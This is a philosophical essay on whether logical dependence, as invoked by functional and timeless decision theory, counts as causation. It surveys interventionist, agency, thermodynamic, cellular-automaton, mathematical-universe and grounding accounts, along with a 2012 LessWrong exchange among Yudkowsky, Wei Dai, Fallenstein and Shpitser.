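It also excludes much of what we ordinarily call causation. If a gardener goes away and his plants die, nothing has passed from him to them. Dowe accepts that such cases aren't strictly causation and analyses them using counterfactuals about what would have caused what. A transfer also doesn't explain everything about the events it connects. A calculator's battery supplies energy to the screen whichever number appears. The energy supply explains why the screen lights up but not why it shows 669186 rather than 669168, which depends on how the circuits would have responded to other inputs.

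The exchange of momentum has no direction of its own, either. In the reversed film, the second ball gives momentum to the first. A critic who relies on this account can object that logical dependence lacks a physical connection, but not that it lacks a direction, because the critic needs something beyond the account to give physical causation a direction.

### What an experimenter could change

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward instead argues that, roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must override whatever normally sets X and affect Y only through X. Pearl's surgery represents the same idea on a graph.

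Heitmann uses a set of drug data to show how much depends on the direction of an arrow.

| | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Everyone | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The drug seems to help people overall while harming both those with low blood pressure and those with high. If high blood pressure makes people irritable, so that they skip their medicine, then we should compare patients with similar blood pressure, and the drug is harmful. A randomized trial in this population would show 83% recovering without the drug and 78% with it. If instead the drug lowers blood pressure, then the bottom row is the right comparison, and the same trial would show 78% recovering without the drug and 83% with it. The table is consistent with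 both explanations, but they predict opposite trial results.

Whether logical dependence counts as causal depends on which interventions count as possible. Woodward doesn't require that anyone be able to carry them out. Nobody can move the moon, but we can consistently describe moving it and thereby changing the tides, whereas any description of changing 678 × 987 is inconsistent. Anyone who allows impossible interventions faces all the problems of counterpossibles. They must also change the product without affecting the calculator's display by any other route, even though its circuits depend on the rest of arithmetic too. They could intervene on the twins' source code instead, but the code is an ordinary common cause.

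A realist can fairly say that Woodward's account doesn't build causation out of anything more basic. The definition of an intervention already mentions causes, and Heitmann reports Woodward's warning that we may be unable to say which counterfactuals matter without referring to causal structure. The realist could define logical arrows by logical interventions and accept a similar circularity. But doctors can run the drug trial, and its result can prove their assumed arrow wrong, while no trial could do that for an arrow leading out of a product.

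### The standpoint of someone choosing

Russell thought people believe causes "operate" because they liken them to acts of will, which he considered a mistake. Frank Ramsey, in 1929, and later Huw Price based accounts of causation on the link with action. In the version Peter Menzies and Price published in 1993, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B.

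The direction of causation comes from how an agent deliberates. An observer can treat your act as evidence about your past. While you are deciding, though, you treat the act as open, and Ramsey thought that from your position it is no evidence about what has already happened. As you compare your options, you hold the past fixed and let the future vary. On Price's view, creatures who remembered what we call the future and planned for what we call the past would see causes running the other way.

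One objection is that "bring about" is already a causal expression. Menzies and Price reply that we learn what it means from the experience of acting, much as we learn what "red" means by seeing red things. Another objection is that nobody can bring about an earthquake. Menzies and Price answer that the movement of continental plates is intrinsically similar to smaller processes that people can manipulate.

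This account treats physical and logical causality in much the same way. If cooperating is an effective means for a twin to get her copy to cooperate, her choice causes the copy's, even though nothing passes between them. An instrumentalist who accepts this can still say that the causal arrow from her choice to the copy's is a product of her point of view, but he has to say the same about the arrow from the sprinkler to the wet grass.

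However, the relation that qualifies is between two choices. No agent brings about an arithmetical product, so the account doesn't support the idea that an arithmetical fact causes a display. It also doesn't determine whether cooperating is an effective means. That depends on whether the twin treats her physical act or her program's output as open, which CDT and FDT already disagree about.

### A direction that comes from the early universe

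David Albert and Barry Loewer trace the direction of causation to how the universe began. Their system, the Mentaculus, combines the fundamental laws with the claims that the universe started in a state of very low entropy and that probability is spread evenly over all the microscopic states that fit this beginning. Entropy measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements fit a large-scale description, so a glass of warm water with an ice cube in it has less entropy than the same glass after the ice has melted.

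Suppose you find a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water. Almost every microscopic arrangement that fits what you see leads to more melting. Because the laws of physics work equally well backwards, almost every one also traces back to a time when the glass held only water, from which the ice formed by itself. The universe's low-entropy beginning rules out that absurd history without changing the prediction that the ice will keep melting.

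Loewer evaluates a counterfactual about a decision by considering worlds whose large-scale state at that moment matches ours, apart from the decision. A tiny difference in your brain can determine whether you turn on the sprinkler, and so whether the lawn is wet an hour later. But yesterday's weather has left puddles, photographs and memories. Given those traces and the universe's low-entropy beginning, yesterday would have been much the same whichever you chose.

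Heitmann combines this with structural causal models, usually assuming classical mechanics for simplicity. He argues that it explains why causes come before their effects, why causal graphs contain no loops, and why the Markov condition holds. He compares the direction of time to the difference between up and down, which comes from the Earth's gravity rather than from space itself. The analogy goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann.

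If this is right, the direction of physical causation isn't basic, but its source doesn't depend on what anybody knows or wants. Mathematics has no early state, of low entropy or otherwise, so a realist about logical causality would have to find another source for its direction.

### Reading causes from resemblance

In his post *Timeless Causality* (2008), Yudkowsky looked for a causal direction that doesn't presuppose time. He was responding to the physicist Julian Barbour, who holds that time isn't fundamental. Suppose we have a long row of snapshots, each recording two variables, with no label to show which end came first. We know only that each pair of values generates the next two values separately and partly by chance.

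If causes run from left to right across three neighbouring snapshots, then once you know both left-hand values, knowing one middle value doesn't help you infer the other. But it does help if you know the right-hand values. The sprinkler and burglar alarm examples showed the same two patterns. Effects of a shared cause are independent once you know the cause, and causes of a shared effect become dependent once you know the effect.

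A commenter gave an example in which the two values don't arise separately. He buys two windows of equal mass with money from two accounts, and vandals break both, leaving one pile of glass indoors and another outdoors. The amounts he paid don't determine the mass of either window, since the price of glass can vary, so even when they are known, the mass of one window gives information about the other. The masses of the two piles do determine it, because each window weighs half the total. Yudkowsky's test therefore implies that the broken glass caused the purchase.

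The test also fails when each state has exactly one possible predecessor and one possible successor, as in classical mechanics, because each neighbouring snapshot then fully determines the middle one. Yudkowsky suggests looking at distant regions in such worlds. If humans colonised remote clusters of galaxies and the expansion of the universe then cut the colonies off from each other, their societies would still be alike. But we would be amazed to meet English-speaking humans from a planet with no history in common with ours. If regions with a shared future but no shared past were regularly alike, we might suspect that causes ran backwards.

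He admits that calling such a meeting surprising reintroduces probability. He also knows the standard view that any arrow of time comes from low entropy at the beginning. He replies that one could compute a universe forwards from an orderly start, step by step, but to get an orderly end one would have to generate vast numbers of universes and discard nearly all of them. A commenter objected that one could compute a universe with an orderly start and reverse the frames. Several others suspected that the arrow of time in his argument still came from entropy.

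If the strangers spoke no human language but had a list of prime numbers, we would expect it to match ours. Languages can differ in countless ways, but the list could only come out one way if both peoples calculated correctly. A realist about logical causality could argue that the primes are a common cause of both lists, but this explains the match without a causal arrow from the primes to anything.

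### If you had acted otherwise

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, and you took the stairs this morning. The laws and the initial conditions of the universe together entail that you did. So in any consistent world where you took the lift, either the initial conditions were different or some event violated our laws. Yet neither the initial conditions nor the laws seem to depend on how you go upstairs.

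J. Dmitri Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the standard answers. David Lewis held that there would have been a small "miracle", an event that violates our laws. Cian Dorr holds that the initial conditions would have been different, and Gallow attributes similar views to Albert and Loewer. Both answers cause problems for CDT. In a case Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed, you are certain that nothing ever breaks the laws, and you must take one of two bets.

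| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better. But suppose Lewis is right. If you take A, you win $10, but if you had taken B, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take B, you win $1, but if you had taken A, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Either way, B looks better by a dollar, so CDT recommends it. If the bets are about the initial conditions instead, Dorr's answer leads to the same bad advice.

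Gallow wants to keep both intuitions, that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same. Schwarz summarizes Gallow's method in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023). One causal model contains your bet and whether a miracle occurs, with no arrow between them. When we set the bet to B, there is still no miracle. A second model contains your bet and the initial conditions, and setting the bet to B leaves the initial conditions unchanged. We can't put all three variables in one model, because Gallow requires every combination of values to be possible, and unbroken laws with the actual initial conditions rule out B. So each claim is true separately, but we can't infer that both would have been true together.

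Schwarz raises eleven objections. One is that the method works only if other worlds are as close to the actual world as it is to itself, and he sees no independent reason to believe they are. He also expects two correct models of parts of the world to fit into one larger model, and asks whether Gallow thinks nobody could represent the world's whole causal structure. And if you should bet that there is no miracle, and should bet that the initial conditions were the actual ones, he can't see how it could be any less clear that you should bet on both together.

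Gallow replied in the comments that he takes no position on whether such claims combine. Two bets can each be reasonable when the combined bet isn't. For example, it may be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, or to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither. He added that a set of models could represent the whole structure, and that richer models would be worth building. Schwarz answered that in a model of everything, setting your bet to B would change the past, break a law or produce a logical impossibility, all of which Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid.

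In a deterministic universe, a causal theorist who imagines acting differently while holding the laws and initial conditions fixed is supposing something impossible, just as FDT does when it supposes that a fixed program gives a different output. She can avoid this by supposing that the universe began differently, which is possible. FDT has no such option when it changes the output of a particular function. But she can't dismiss logical counterfactuals just because it is unclear what to hold fixed, since that is also unclear for causal counterfactuals.

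### When no shared plan explains the match

Yudkowsky introduced logical nodes because he took an unexplained correlation as a sign that something was missing from the graph. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that quantum theory predicts correlations that are not easily explained by adding a node.

A simple game illustrates the problem. Two players go to distant laboratories. In each laboratory, a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to ask "red?" or "blue?", and the player must answer yes or no before any signal could arrive from the other laboratory. The players win if their answers match, unless both were asked "blue?", in which case they win only if their answers differ.

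Suppose they agree in advance how each will answer each question. To win whenever at least one of them hears "red?", both must plan to give the same answer to every question. Then they lose when both hear "blue?". Every plan fails on at least one of the four equally likely pairs of questions, so no plan wins more than 75% of the time. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) explains that any account in which a common cause in the past screens off the answers, with no influence faster than light, amounts to such a random choice between plans.

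Players who share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. Experiments have confirmed such correlations, as *A missing causal principle* (2026) notes, although nobody can use them to send a message. Adding a logical node wouldn't help explain them, because two copies of one program, each responding to its own question, are just another shared plan and win at most 75% of the time.

According to *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (2026), the Markov condition can be kept only by fine-tuning, that is, by postulating causal influences that leave no trace in the observed statistics. Quantum causal models give up the classical condition instead. They keep the arrows but let a node stand for a quantum system. The entangled pair is still a common cause of the two measurement outcomes, but the outcomes remain correlated even given the pair's complete quantum state. Recent versions allow loops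 and cover processes in which two operations happen in no definite order.

These models also separate counterfactual dependence from causal dependence, which go together in Pearl's models. *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) describes quantum cases where one event depends on another counterfactually but not causally, and suggests that this may help explain how the models respect relativity. So even in physics, a counterfactual link between distant events needn't be causal.

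Part of Reichenbach's principle still holds in quantum theory. *Coordination Requires a Common Cause in Quantum Theory* (2026) considers several parties who must all produce the same random result. Different groups of them may share sources, but no source reaches everyone. The paper proves that in quantum theory four such parties can't coordinate perfectly. Neither this result nor Reichenbach's principle applies to the two calculators, because their answer isn't random.

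## Whether physical causation is a kind of mathematical dependence

A realist about logical causality can also argue that physical causation is itself mathematical. Yudkowsky suggested something like this in 2009, when he wrote that you could regard the universe as one big mathematical function with a copy of you inside it. A ball breaking a window and a program's output determining a prediction would then both be cases of one mathematical fact following from others, and it would be odd to dismiss only the second as a modelling device.

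### The exchange of 2012

He defended a version of this view in late 2012, in the comments on *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*, a LessWrong post about how philosophers are trained. The other participants were Wei Dai, Benja Fallenstein (posting as "Benya"), and Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference.

It began with what makes a causal graph causal. Shpitser said that a graph with the right independences is only a statistical model, since a reversed chain fits the same data. To make it causal, you have to add a claim about each variable:

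p(variable | parents) = p(variable | do(parents))

In words, setting a variable's parents to certain values would have the same consequences for it as observing those values. Probability theory alone doesn't imply this. Shpitser's example was a study of proteins that signal to one another. The researchers inferred a graph from their data, then used an RNA molecule to change the level of one protein. This changed the protein downstream but not the one upstream.

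Yudkowsky refused to treat the do-operator as fundamental. "There is no do() in physics", he wrote, since even an experimenter's random numbers come from physical processes. But he held that "there is causality in physics", because on the smallest scale what happens next in a region depends on what has just happened nearby. People build interventions and counterfactuals on top of this physical causality. He admitted that he hadn't reduced causal relations to anything simpler. He called them "a special case of logical relations", but added that we live in "a causal universe rather than a merely logical one".

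Wei Dai found this puzzling. He asked where the direction of causation comes from if the laws of physics are logical relations, which have no direction. He also asked why a decision theory that can handle logical relations in general should single out the causal ones. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to "think like reality", and that there had to be some reason why the known universe is made of causes rather than of logical relations in general. Wei Dai replied that other features of the universe need explaining too, such as that space has three dimensions and that the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. But a decision theory could work just as well in a universe without these features, and he thought it didn't have to depend on causation either. His own theory, UDT, already worked without causal arrows.

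Wei Dai seems to be right about decision theory, but this doesn't help a realist about logical causality. A theory that handles logical relations in general needs logical dependence, but his argument doesn't show that this dependence has a direction.

### Causes in a world of two cells

Fallenstein considered what would follow if physicists discovered that the universe is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life. Fallenstein thought that ordinary probability would be enough to reason about it, without adding causal structure. You could give every possible history the same probability, eliminate those that break the automaton's rule, and then take account of what you know about the boundaries.

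A world with only two cells shows how this works. Each cell is live (1) or dead (0), and one tick of the clock changes them as follows:

left′ ← left AND right

right′ ← left OR right

Four digits describe the two cells at two successive ticks, so there are 16 possible histories. Only these four obey the rule:

| First tick | Second tick |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 |

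Each now has a probability of 1/4. At the first tick the two cells are independent. At the second they aren't, because the left cell is live in 1/4 of the histories and the right cell in 3/4, but both are live in 1/4 rather than 3/16. The probabilities therefore factor as

p(left) × p(right) × p(left′ | left, right) × p(right′ | left, right)

This is what a causal graph with arrows from the first tick to the second requires. Reversing all the arrows would require the second-tick cells to be independent, which they aren't, so there is a causal direction even though nobody put one in.

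Experiments don't need a special operator either. Fallenstein imagined the cells under study as a flat slice through a three-dimensional grid, with dead cells on both sides. An apparatus reaches in through the dead cells and changes one cell in the slice. Someone calculating what happens next can condition on this as she would on any other fact about the boundary. Fallenstein asked why Yudkowsky treated causality as fundamental when it might be only an efficient way of compressing certain probability distributions. Shpitser objected that causality couldn't be just efficient compression, because a causal chain takes up just as much space written backwards.

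### When the rule runs both ways

The AND/OR rule turns two different states, 0 1 and 1 0, into the same state, which Wei Dai had said the laws of physics never do. Here is a rule that doesn't:

left′ ← left XOR right

right′ ← left

| First tick | Second tick |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 1 |

Each state now has exactly one predecessor, so you can also compute the first tick from the second:

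right ← right′ XOR left′

left ← right′

This is the original rule with left and right swapped. The cells are independent at both ticks, and the probabilities factor equally well in both directions. If the columns of the four histories were unlabelled, you couldn't tell which tick came first. This isn't because the automaton is small. Turing Church's *Cellular automata, downward causation, and libertarian determinism* discusses a reversible automaton called Rule 37R, and supposes that a big enough version could contain conscious beings.

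Boundary conditions can still give the arrows a direction. Suppose that at the first tick each cell has a 90% chance of being live, independently of the other. At the second tick, the left cell has a 10% chance of being live if the right cell is live and a 90% chance if the right cell is dead. The cells go from independent to strongly dependent, so the arrows run from the first tick to the second. If the cells were instead independent at the second tick, each with a 90% chance of being live, the arrows would run the other way. The rule doesn't determine which tick has the independent cells, just as the laws of classical mechanics don't determine which end of the universe has low entropy.

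The rule also doesn't settle what would have happened if one cell in the middle of a long history had been different. Either the past would have been different as well as the future, which is Dorr's answer, or the change would have broken the rule, which is Lewis's.

Wolfram's *On the Nature of Time* defines one event as coming before another if the second needs the first one's output as its input. This definition works in his model of physics, where a rule rewrites a network step by step, but it doesn't settle the order in the XOR world, where you can compute either tick from the other. In an email discussion, *RE: The Time Deniers*, one participant accepts this kind of symmetry and thinks of causal structure as a pattern of links that has no built-in direction and could be the same if you computed everything in reverse. The other replies that causality is "in the eye of the beholder", a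 way of interpreting events that suits some universes and not others.

### Whether the exact rule contains any causes

Shpitser replied to Fallenstein that whether there is causation depends on the level of description. He saw none at the level of the automaton's exact rule, because that level has no agents with actuators, such as arms, that can push on their surroundings. A coarser description does have such agents, and the do-operator is useful to them. According to a commenter on *The Fabric of Real Things*, Pearl made a similar point in a lecture, that causality disappears if you study the entire universe at once. Surgery sets a variable from outside the model, which is impossible when the model covers the entire universe.

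Shpitser was content to call causality a "useful fiction", like real numbers or derivatives. He compared the do-operator to the plus sign, saying that we use addition to represent regularities in how objects behave when we handle them, and the do-operator to represent regularities in what happens when something with actuators acts.

Yudkowsky replied that if causality is a useful fiction, it must correspond to some useful nonfiction, and asked what that was. He thought that only the actual world, together with what follows logically from axioms, can make a statement true, so universes that never existed can't.

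For ordinary causes, part of the answer is that causal models correctly predict what happens in cases nobody has tried. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who has thrown a lot of rocks at trees can predict what will happen the first time she throws one at a window. The particles in the rock and the glass behave in ways that make her prediction come true, whatever she believes about them.

An instrumentalist about logical causality can also answer Yudkowsky's question. The arrows from the twins' shared program to their two machines rest on the facts that both machines run the program correctly on the same input and that the program gives a certain output on that input. These facts are enough to explain why the twins' choices always match. Neither is about one thing being upstream of another, so the fiction can be useful even if the direction of its arrows corresponds to nothing in reality.

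### Worlds that must be solved as a whole

Yudkowsky tried to explain what is special about causal universes in *Causal Universes* (2012). His example of a non-causal universe comes from the Harry Potter books, in which a device called a Time-Turner sends people back an hour. They can't change history, because whatever they do in the past has already happened.

A time machine that changed history would be easier to simulate than a Time-Turner. The computer would save a copy of the universe at every moment. When someone set off at 9 p.m., it would reload the copy from 8 p.m., add the traveller and carry on. The order of the computer's steps would then give a clear order of causes. With a Time-Turner, the states of the world at 8 p.m. and 9 p.m. depend on each other, so the computer cannot compute either one first.

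A single cell is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that its state at the second tick is a copy of its state at the third. What can happen depends on how the third tick depends on the second:

| State at the third tick | Consistent histories |
|---|---|
| Same as at the second | Two: live at both, or dead at both |
| Opposite of the second | None |
| Live in any case | One: live at both |

Yudkowsky adds one time-travelling cell to a four-by-four Game of Life that lasts three ticks. To find the permitted histories, a computer could go through all the combinations of 48 live or dead cells, about 281 trillion, and discard those that break the rules. He thinks a cluster of ordinary machines could manage it. Without time travel, a computer that knew the first tick would only have to apply the rule 32 times. With time travel, the same first tick can be consistent with the time-travelling cell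 being live and with its being dead, and nothing in that world explains why it is one rather than the other.

In a causal universe, you can work out each part from a few neighbouring parts you have already worked out, without searching through whole histories. Yudkowsky thinks modern physics looks like a continuous version of this. What happens at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings a moment earlier, and the speed of light limits how far those surroundings extend.

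Logic doesn't guarantee that our universe is like this. As *Time Travel and Computing* explains, special relativity doesn't by itself rule out particles that travel faster than light. If you used such particles to send a message to a distant relay moving away quickly, the reply could reach you before you sent the message. Most physicists took this as a reason to doubt that the particles exist, and nobody has detected any.

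Time loops would also affect computing. One commenter on *Causal Universes* mentions a result by Scott Aaronson that computers with time loops could quickly solve a large class of problems thought to take exponential time. Another replies that the machines would have to be exponentially reliable instead. This is probably because a breakdown can also make a history consistent, so a breakdown must be even less likely than guessing the right answer.

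Step-by-step computability separates causal universes from merely logical ones, but it doesn't give them a direction. The XOR world can be computed step by step in both directions, so Yudkowsky's distinction doesn't answer Wei Dai's question about where the direction comes from.

It also suggests that only some logical dependence resembles causation. When a predictor runs an agent's program and then fills a box, you can compute everything in order. But two agents who predict each other may form a loop. If each copies the other's predicted move, there are two consistent outcomes, as in the first row of the table. If one copies and the other does the opposite, there are none. Real predictors run in ordinary time, so at least one of them has to stop and guess, but the requirement that both predict correctly doesn't determine which prediction to compute first. The causal relations in physics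 may well be a special case of mathematical relations, but they have an order that mathematical relations in general don't have, so a realist about logical causality can't assume that other mathematical relations are ordered in the same way.

### Specifying everything compactly

Drescher remarked in 2009 that physical laws compactly specify all of space-time once the initial conditions are given. His remark offers another criterion for setting physical causation apart.

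In the Game of Life, the first tick and the rule can specify a history far longer than themselves. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, run for 1,000 ticks, has a history of a billion digits. The first tick takes only a million digits, and the rule can be written as a table of 512, one for each possible arrangement of a cell and its eight neighbours. In a world with a time loop, the rule and the first tick may not be enough, because more than one history can fit them.

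Drescher's criterion gives physical laws a standing that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. It favours the fundamental laws over every arrow in an everyday causal graph, whether physical or logical, because those laws and the initial conditions already specify everything that happens. An arrow from an agent's output to her distant twin's choice adds nothing to that specification, which supports the view that physical causation is basic and logical causality is a device that borrows its form. But an arrow from the sprinkler to the wet grass adds nothing either, so the criterion doesn't favour everyday physical arrows over logical ones.

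A few axioms specify the product of any two numbers, so compact specification doesn't separate physics from mathematics. It doesn't pick out a direction either, because with a reversible rule the state at the last tick specifies the history as compactly as the state at the first. Drescher didn't insist on a sharp boundary between physics and mathematics. He described the agent in his theory as physical rather than Platonic, "except insofar as physics itself is Platonic".

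### If the universe is a mathematical structure

The physicist Max Tegmark goes further than any of them. In 1998 he proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and in *The Mathematical Universe* (2008) he argued that our universe is one of these structures. He assumes that a physical reality exists independently of human beings. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle", which get their meaning from human experience. That would leave only abstract items and the relations between them, which together form what mathematicians call a structure. Tegmark holds that if the universe and the structure correspond perfectly, they are the same thing.

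Critics object to the last step, because a complete description of a calculator isn't a calculator. The step works only if there is nothing more to a thing than its structure. The mathematician Max Newman raised a related problem in 1928, responding to Russell's view that structure is all we know of the physical world. If you say only that some relations with a certain structure hold among things, you say little more than how many things there are, since anyone can define suitable relations on a large enough collection. Putnam's argument about the rock relies on the same ease of defining relations. Tegmark could reply that the relations in his universe are part of its structure from the start, so nobody has to define them on a collection of things. Someone who thinks that physical things have a nature beyond their relations won't accept this.

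The hypothesis is also hard to test. It predicts that physicists will go on finding mathematical regularities, but so do many less ambitious views. If every structure exists, we would need a way to weight them to say what an observer should expect to see, and there is no agreed way to do this. Tegmark considered allowing only computable structures, which would avoid some problems with undecidable statements. But most successful physical theories use continuous quantities, which don't obviously fit this restriction.

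Yudkowsky noted that causal universes would make up only a tiny part of a multiverse of all mathematical structures, yet we live in one. He took this as a hint that merely logical universes can't be real, or can't contain people, though he wouldn't give them a probability of zero. A commenter on his essay pointed out that if simpler universes count for more, and causal universes are much easier to compute, then we should expect to find ourselves in one even if the others exist too.

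If Tegmark is right, one common objection to logical causality, that it is unreal because it is only mathematical, would fail, since the dependence of wet grass on a sprinkler would be mathematical too. The product of 678 and 987 would also exist as fully as the calculators do.

Even if physical causation is a kind of mathematical dependence, the product of two numbers wouldn't have effects. A mathematical structure that contains a universe also contains that universe's time and boundary conditions, which could give a direction to the causes inside it, but the multiplication table contains nothing similar.

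Ordinary and logical counterfactuals would also still differ. If every structure exists, there is one much like our universe in which somebody left the sprinkler off, and we can look there to see what would have happened to the grass. But there is no structure in which ordinary multiplication makes 678 × 987 equal to 669168, or in which a given program, run correctly, returns something other than its actual output. Other structures contain different programs, or machines that make mistakes, but causal theorists and followers of FDT would still disagree about which of those structures to consult.

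Rejecting the hypothesis wouldn't undermine the belief in logical dependence either. Two working calculators would give the same answer to the same multiplication even in a universe that wasn't made of mathematics.

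## Dependence that is real but not causal

If two distant calculators agree no matter what the universe is made of, logical dependence may matter without being causal. It could be an objective relation that gives an agent a reason to act, even though computations don't cause anything. Drescher defended a similar view in *Good and Real* (2006), three years before Yudkowsky posted the ingredients of timeless decision theory.

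### Means that don't cause their ends

Drescher begins with choice in a deterministic world. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he imagines a computer simulation in which an agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program already determines which way the agent will go. The agent still works out what would happen if it went each way, and goes towards the fruit because it prefers that outcome. It avoids the cliff because it considered what would happen if it stepped off. Drescher holds that choosing consists of this process. Tom Clark's 2006 review of Drescher's book *Good and Real*, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes the book's comparison with a motor, which really exerts force even if the outcome was predetermined.

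This definition of choice requires only that something would be the case if the agent acted in a certain way, and Drescher thinks that can be true of things the act doesn't cause. He defines a predicate, P, which is true of the total state of the universe at some moment if the laws of physics lead from that state to his right hand being raised a billion years later. If he wants P to have been true a billion years ago, he only has to raise his right hand now. This doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about whether P was true as about whether to raise his hand.

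This example proves less than it seems to, because wanting P to have been true is hardly different from wanting to raise your hand now. But the agent in Newcomb's problem wants the million dollars for its own sake, and Drescher thinks her choice is linked to the money in the same way that raising your hand is linked to P. When the predictor examined the universe, it either was or wasn't in a state that would lead her to take one box. She takes one box if and only if it was, and the predictor filled the box if and only if it was. So she can take one box as a means to getting the million without causing it to be there. Drescher says the same about the case where both boxes are transparent and she can see the money. He thinks the box would be empty if she took both, even though it is in fact full and nothing can change that.

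An account like this has to exclude ordinary correlations. Clark mentions that the book leads up to Newcomb's problem with the example of crossing a street safely. A careful pedestrian crosses only when nothing is coming, so her crossing is excellent evidence that the road is clear. But she can't clear the road by stepping into it. Her crossing is good evidence only because she looks first, and it stops being evidence if she steps out in order to clear the road. In Newcomb's problem, the link between choice and prediction remains even when the chooser tries to use it, because the predictor simulates whatever reasoning she goes through, including "I'll take one box for the sake of the million".

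That suggests a criterion that fits Drescher's verdicts: an act is a means to an end if the link between them would still hold when the agent acted for the sake of that end. This isn't a full theory, and Drescher says in the talk that he doesn't have a convincing theory of the "would be-if" relation. He adds that David Lewis's and Judea Pearl's accounts of counterfactuals may not be the right ones for making choices. He describes the book's theory as "modified evidentialist" and, according to Wei Dai, later considered it inadequate.

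*Good and Real* (2009), a blog review of Drescher's book of the same name, objects that there is no room for a third kind of relation, between correlation and causation. The reviewer sees no reason to count Drescher's relation as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to a causal one. The reviewer prefers to say that one-boxing does cause the money to be in the box, because the agent makes her choice before she notices that it is irrevocable. This explanation works if the predictor examined a choice she had already made, but not for a twin on another planet, whom no earlier stage of her choice could have affected.

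The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had already described the twin's position without using Drescher's terms. He imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie describes himself as "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He says this isn't true causation but is just as good a way to get a bird killed. He also distinguishes having evidence that the double would throw from the fact that the double would throw. A critic can reply that the double throws whichever theory is right, and that the dispute is about whether the double's throw depends on Leslie's.

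Drescher thinks his conclusion also applies when no one has simulated anyone else. In his prisoner's dilemma, both players are competent enough to find the correct solution, and both know that they are. He compares predicting the other player's choice to predicting someone's answer to a sum by adding the numbers yourself. If cooperating is the correct solution, both players will find it, so each should expect the other to make the same choice. He grants that he knows of no satisfactory treatment of players who are not perfectly rational.

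A commenter on the talk thought Drescher conceded too much by calling the agent's act inalterable. The laws rule out a different act only given the earlier state of the universe, which could have been different. That argument doesn't apply when the act is the output of a fixed function.

### Grounding

Many philosophers now use the term "grounding" for non-causal dependence of one fact on another. In an example from Jaegwon Kim, Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died. This happened at once, however far away she was, and no signal had to reach her. His death made her a widow without causing a change in her, because part of being a widow is having had a husband who has died. These philosophers say that his death grounds her widowhood.

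Grounding can have a direction even between facts that can't hold without each other. Socrates exists in exactly those possible worlds where the statement "Socrates exists" is true, but the statement is true because he exists, not the other way round. A realist about logical dependence needs a relation like this, because implication and probability don't always provide a direction in mathematics. The intuition that 27 − 25 = 2 helps make it true that there are exactly two such pairs of powers also seems to be about grounding. A general fact of this kind holds because of its instances, and we needn't suppose that they cause it.

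In 2016 Jonathan Schaffer proposed modelling grounding with the structural equations that Pearl uses for causation. Schaffer, in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, discusses how two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. A small model of this could have a variable for each atom, equal to 1 if the atom is present and 0 if it isn't, and another for whether the three are bonded together:

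molecule ← hydrogen₁ × hydrogen₂ × oxygen × bonded

If all four are 1, the molecule exists. If we set either hydrogen variable to 0, it doesn't. A further equation gives its mass in atomic units, rounded to whole numbers:

mass ← mass of hydrogen₁ + mass of hydrogen₂ + mass of oxygen

With ordinary atoms this is 1 + 1 + 16 = 18. If we replace one hydrogen atom with deuterium, which has a mass of 2, the total rises to 19. As in the sprinkler model, the equation runs in one direction, from the masses of the parts to the mass of the whole.

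Schaffer points out that someone has to supply the functions. Some philosophers deny that atoms ever make up anything, and they would set "molecule" to 0 whatever the atoms did, though it may seem obvious that suitably bonded atoms make a molecule. Schaffer concludes that the equations rely on substantive principles about when wholes exist and what they are like. Similarly, when a logical node represents a program's output, writing an equation that leads from it to a machine's display doesn't prove that the display depends on the output in that way.

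Koslicki (2015), in *Where grounding and causation part ways*, doubts that structural equations carry over easily from causation to grounding. Many relations have the same formal structure as causation and grounding but are neither. For example, the string "cat" is part of "cater", which is part of "caterpillar". Parthood orders these strings with the shortest at the bottom, but "cat" doesn't ground "caterpillar" just by being part of it.

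The equations can represent both kinds of dependence, but only in the causal model does surgery on them describe something an experimenter could do, such as turning on a sprinkler by hand. If we delete the arrows into "molecule" and set it to 0, we get three atoms bonded in the usual way and no molecule. Anyone who accepts the original equation as a principle about what molecules are must regard this as impossible.

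### Is grounding a kind of causation?

Alastair Wilson argued in 2018 that grounding is a kind of causation. On his account, grounding and ordinary causation both consist in facts about what would change under an intervention. In ordinary causation a law of nature links the cause to its effect, while in grounding a metaphysical principle links the ground to what it grounds. He is willing to consider impossible interventions.

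If Wilson is right, the middle position may be unstable, because someone who says that the twins' acts depend non-causally on a mathematical fact might actually be describing causation. That could support realism about logical causality, but the realist would also have to accept Wilson's impossible interventions and the problems of counterpossibles.

Sara Bernstein argued in 2016 that the similarities between grounding and causation are superficial. Causes normally take time to produce their effects, while grounds exist together with what they ground. Causation also comes in varieties that grounding seems to lack. If two people throw rocks at a bottle, the faster rock can cause it to break even though the slower one would have broken it a moment later. It is hard to find a case where one ground preempts another in this way.

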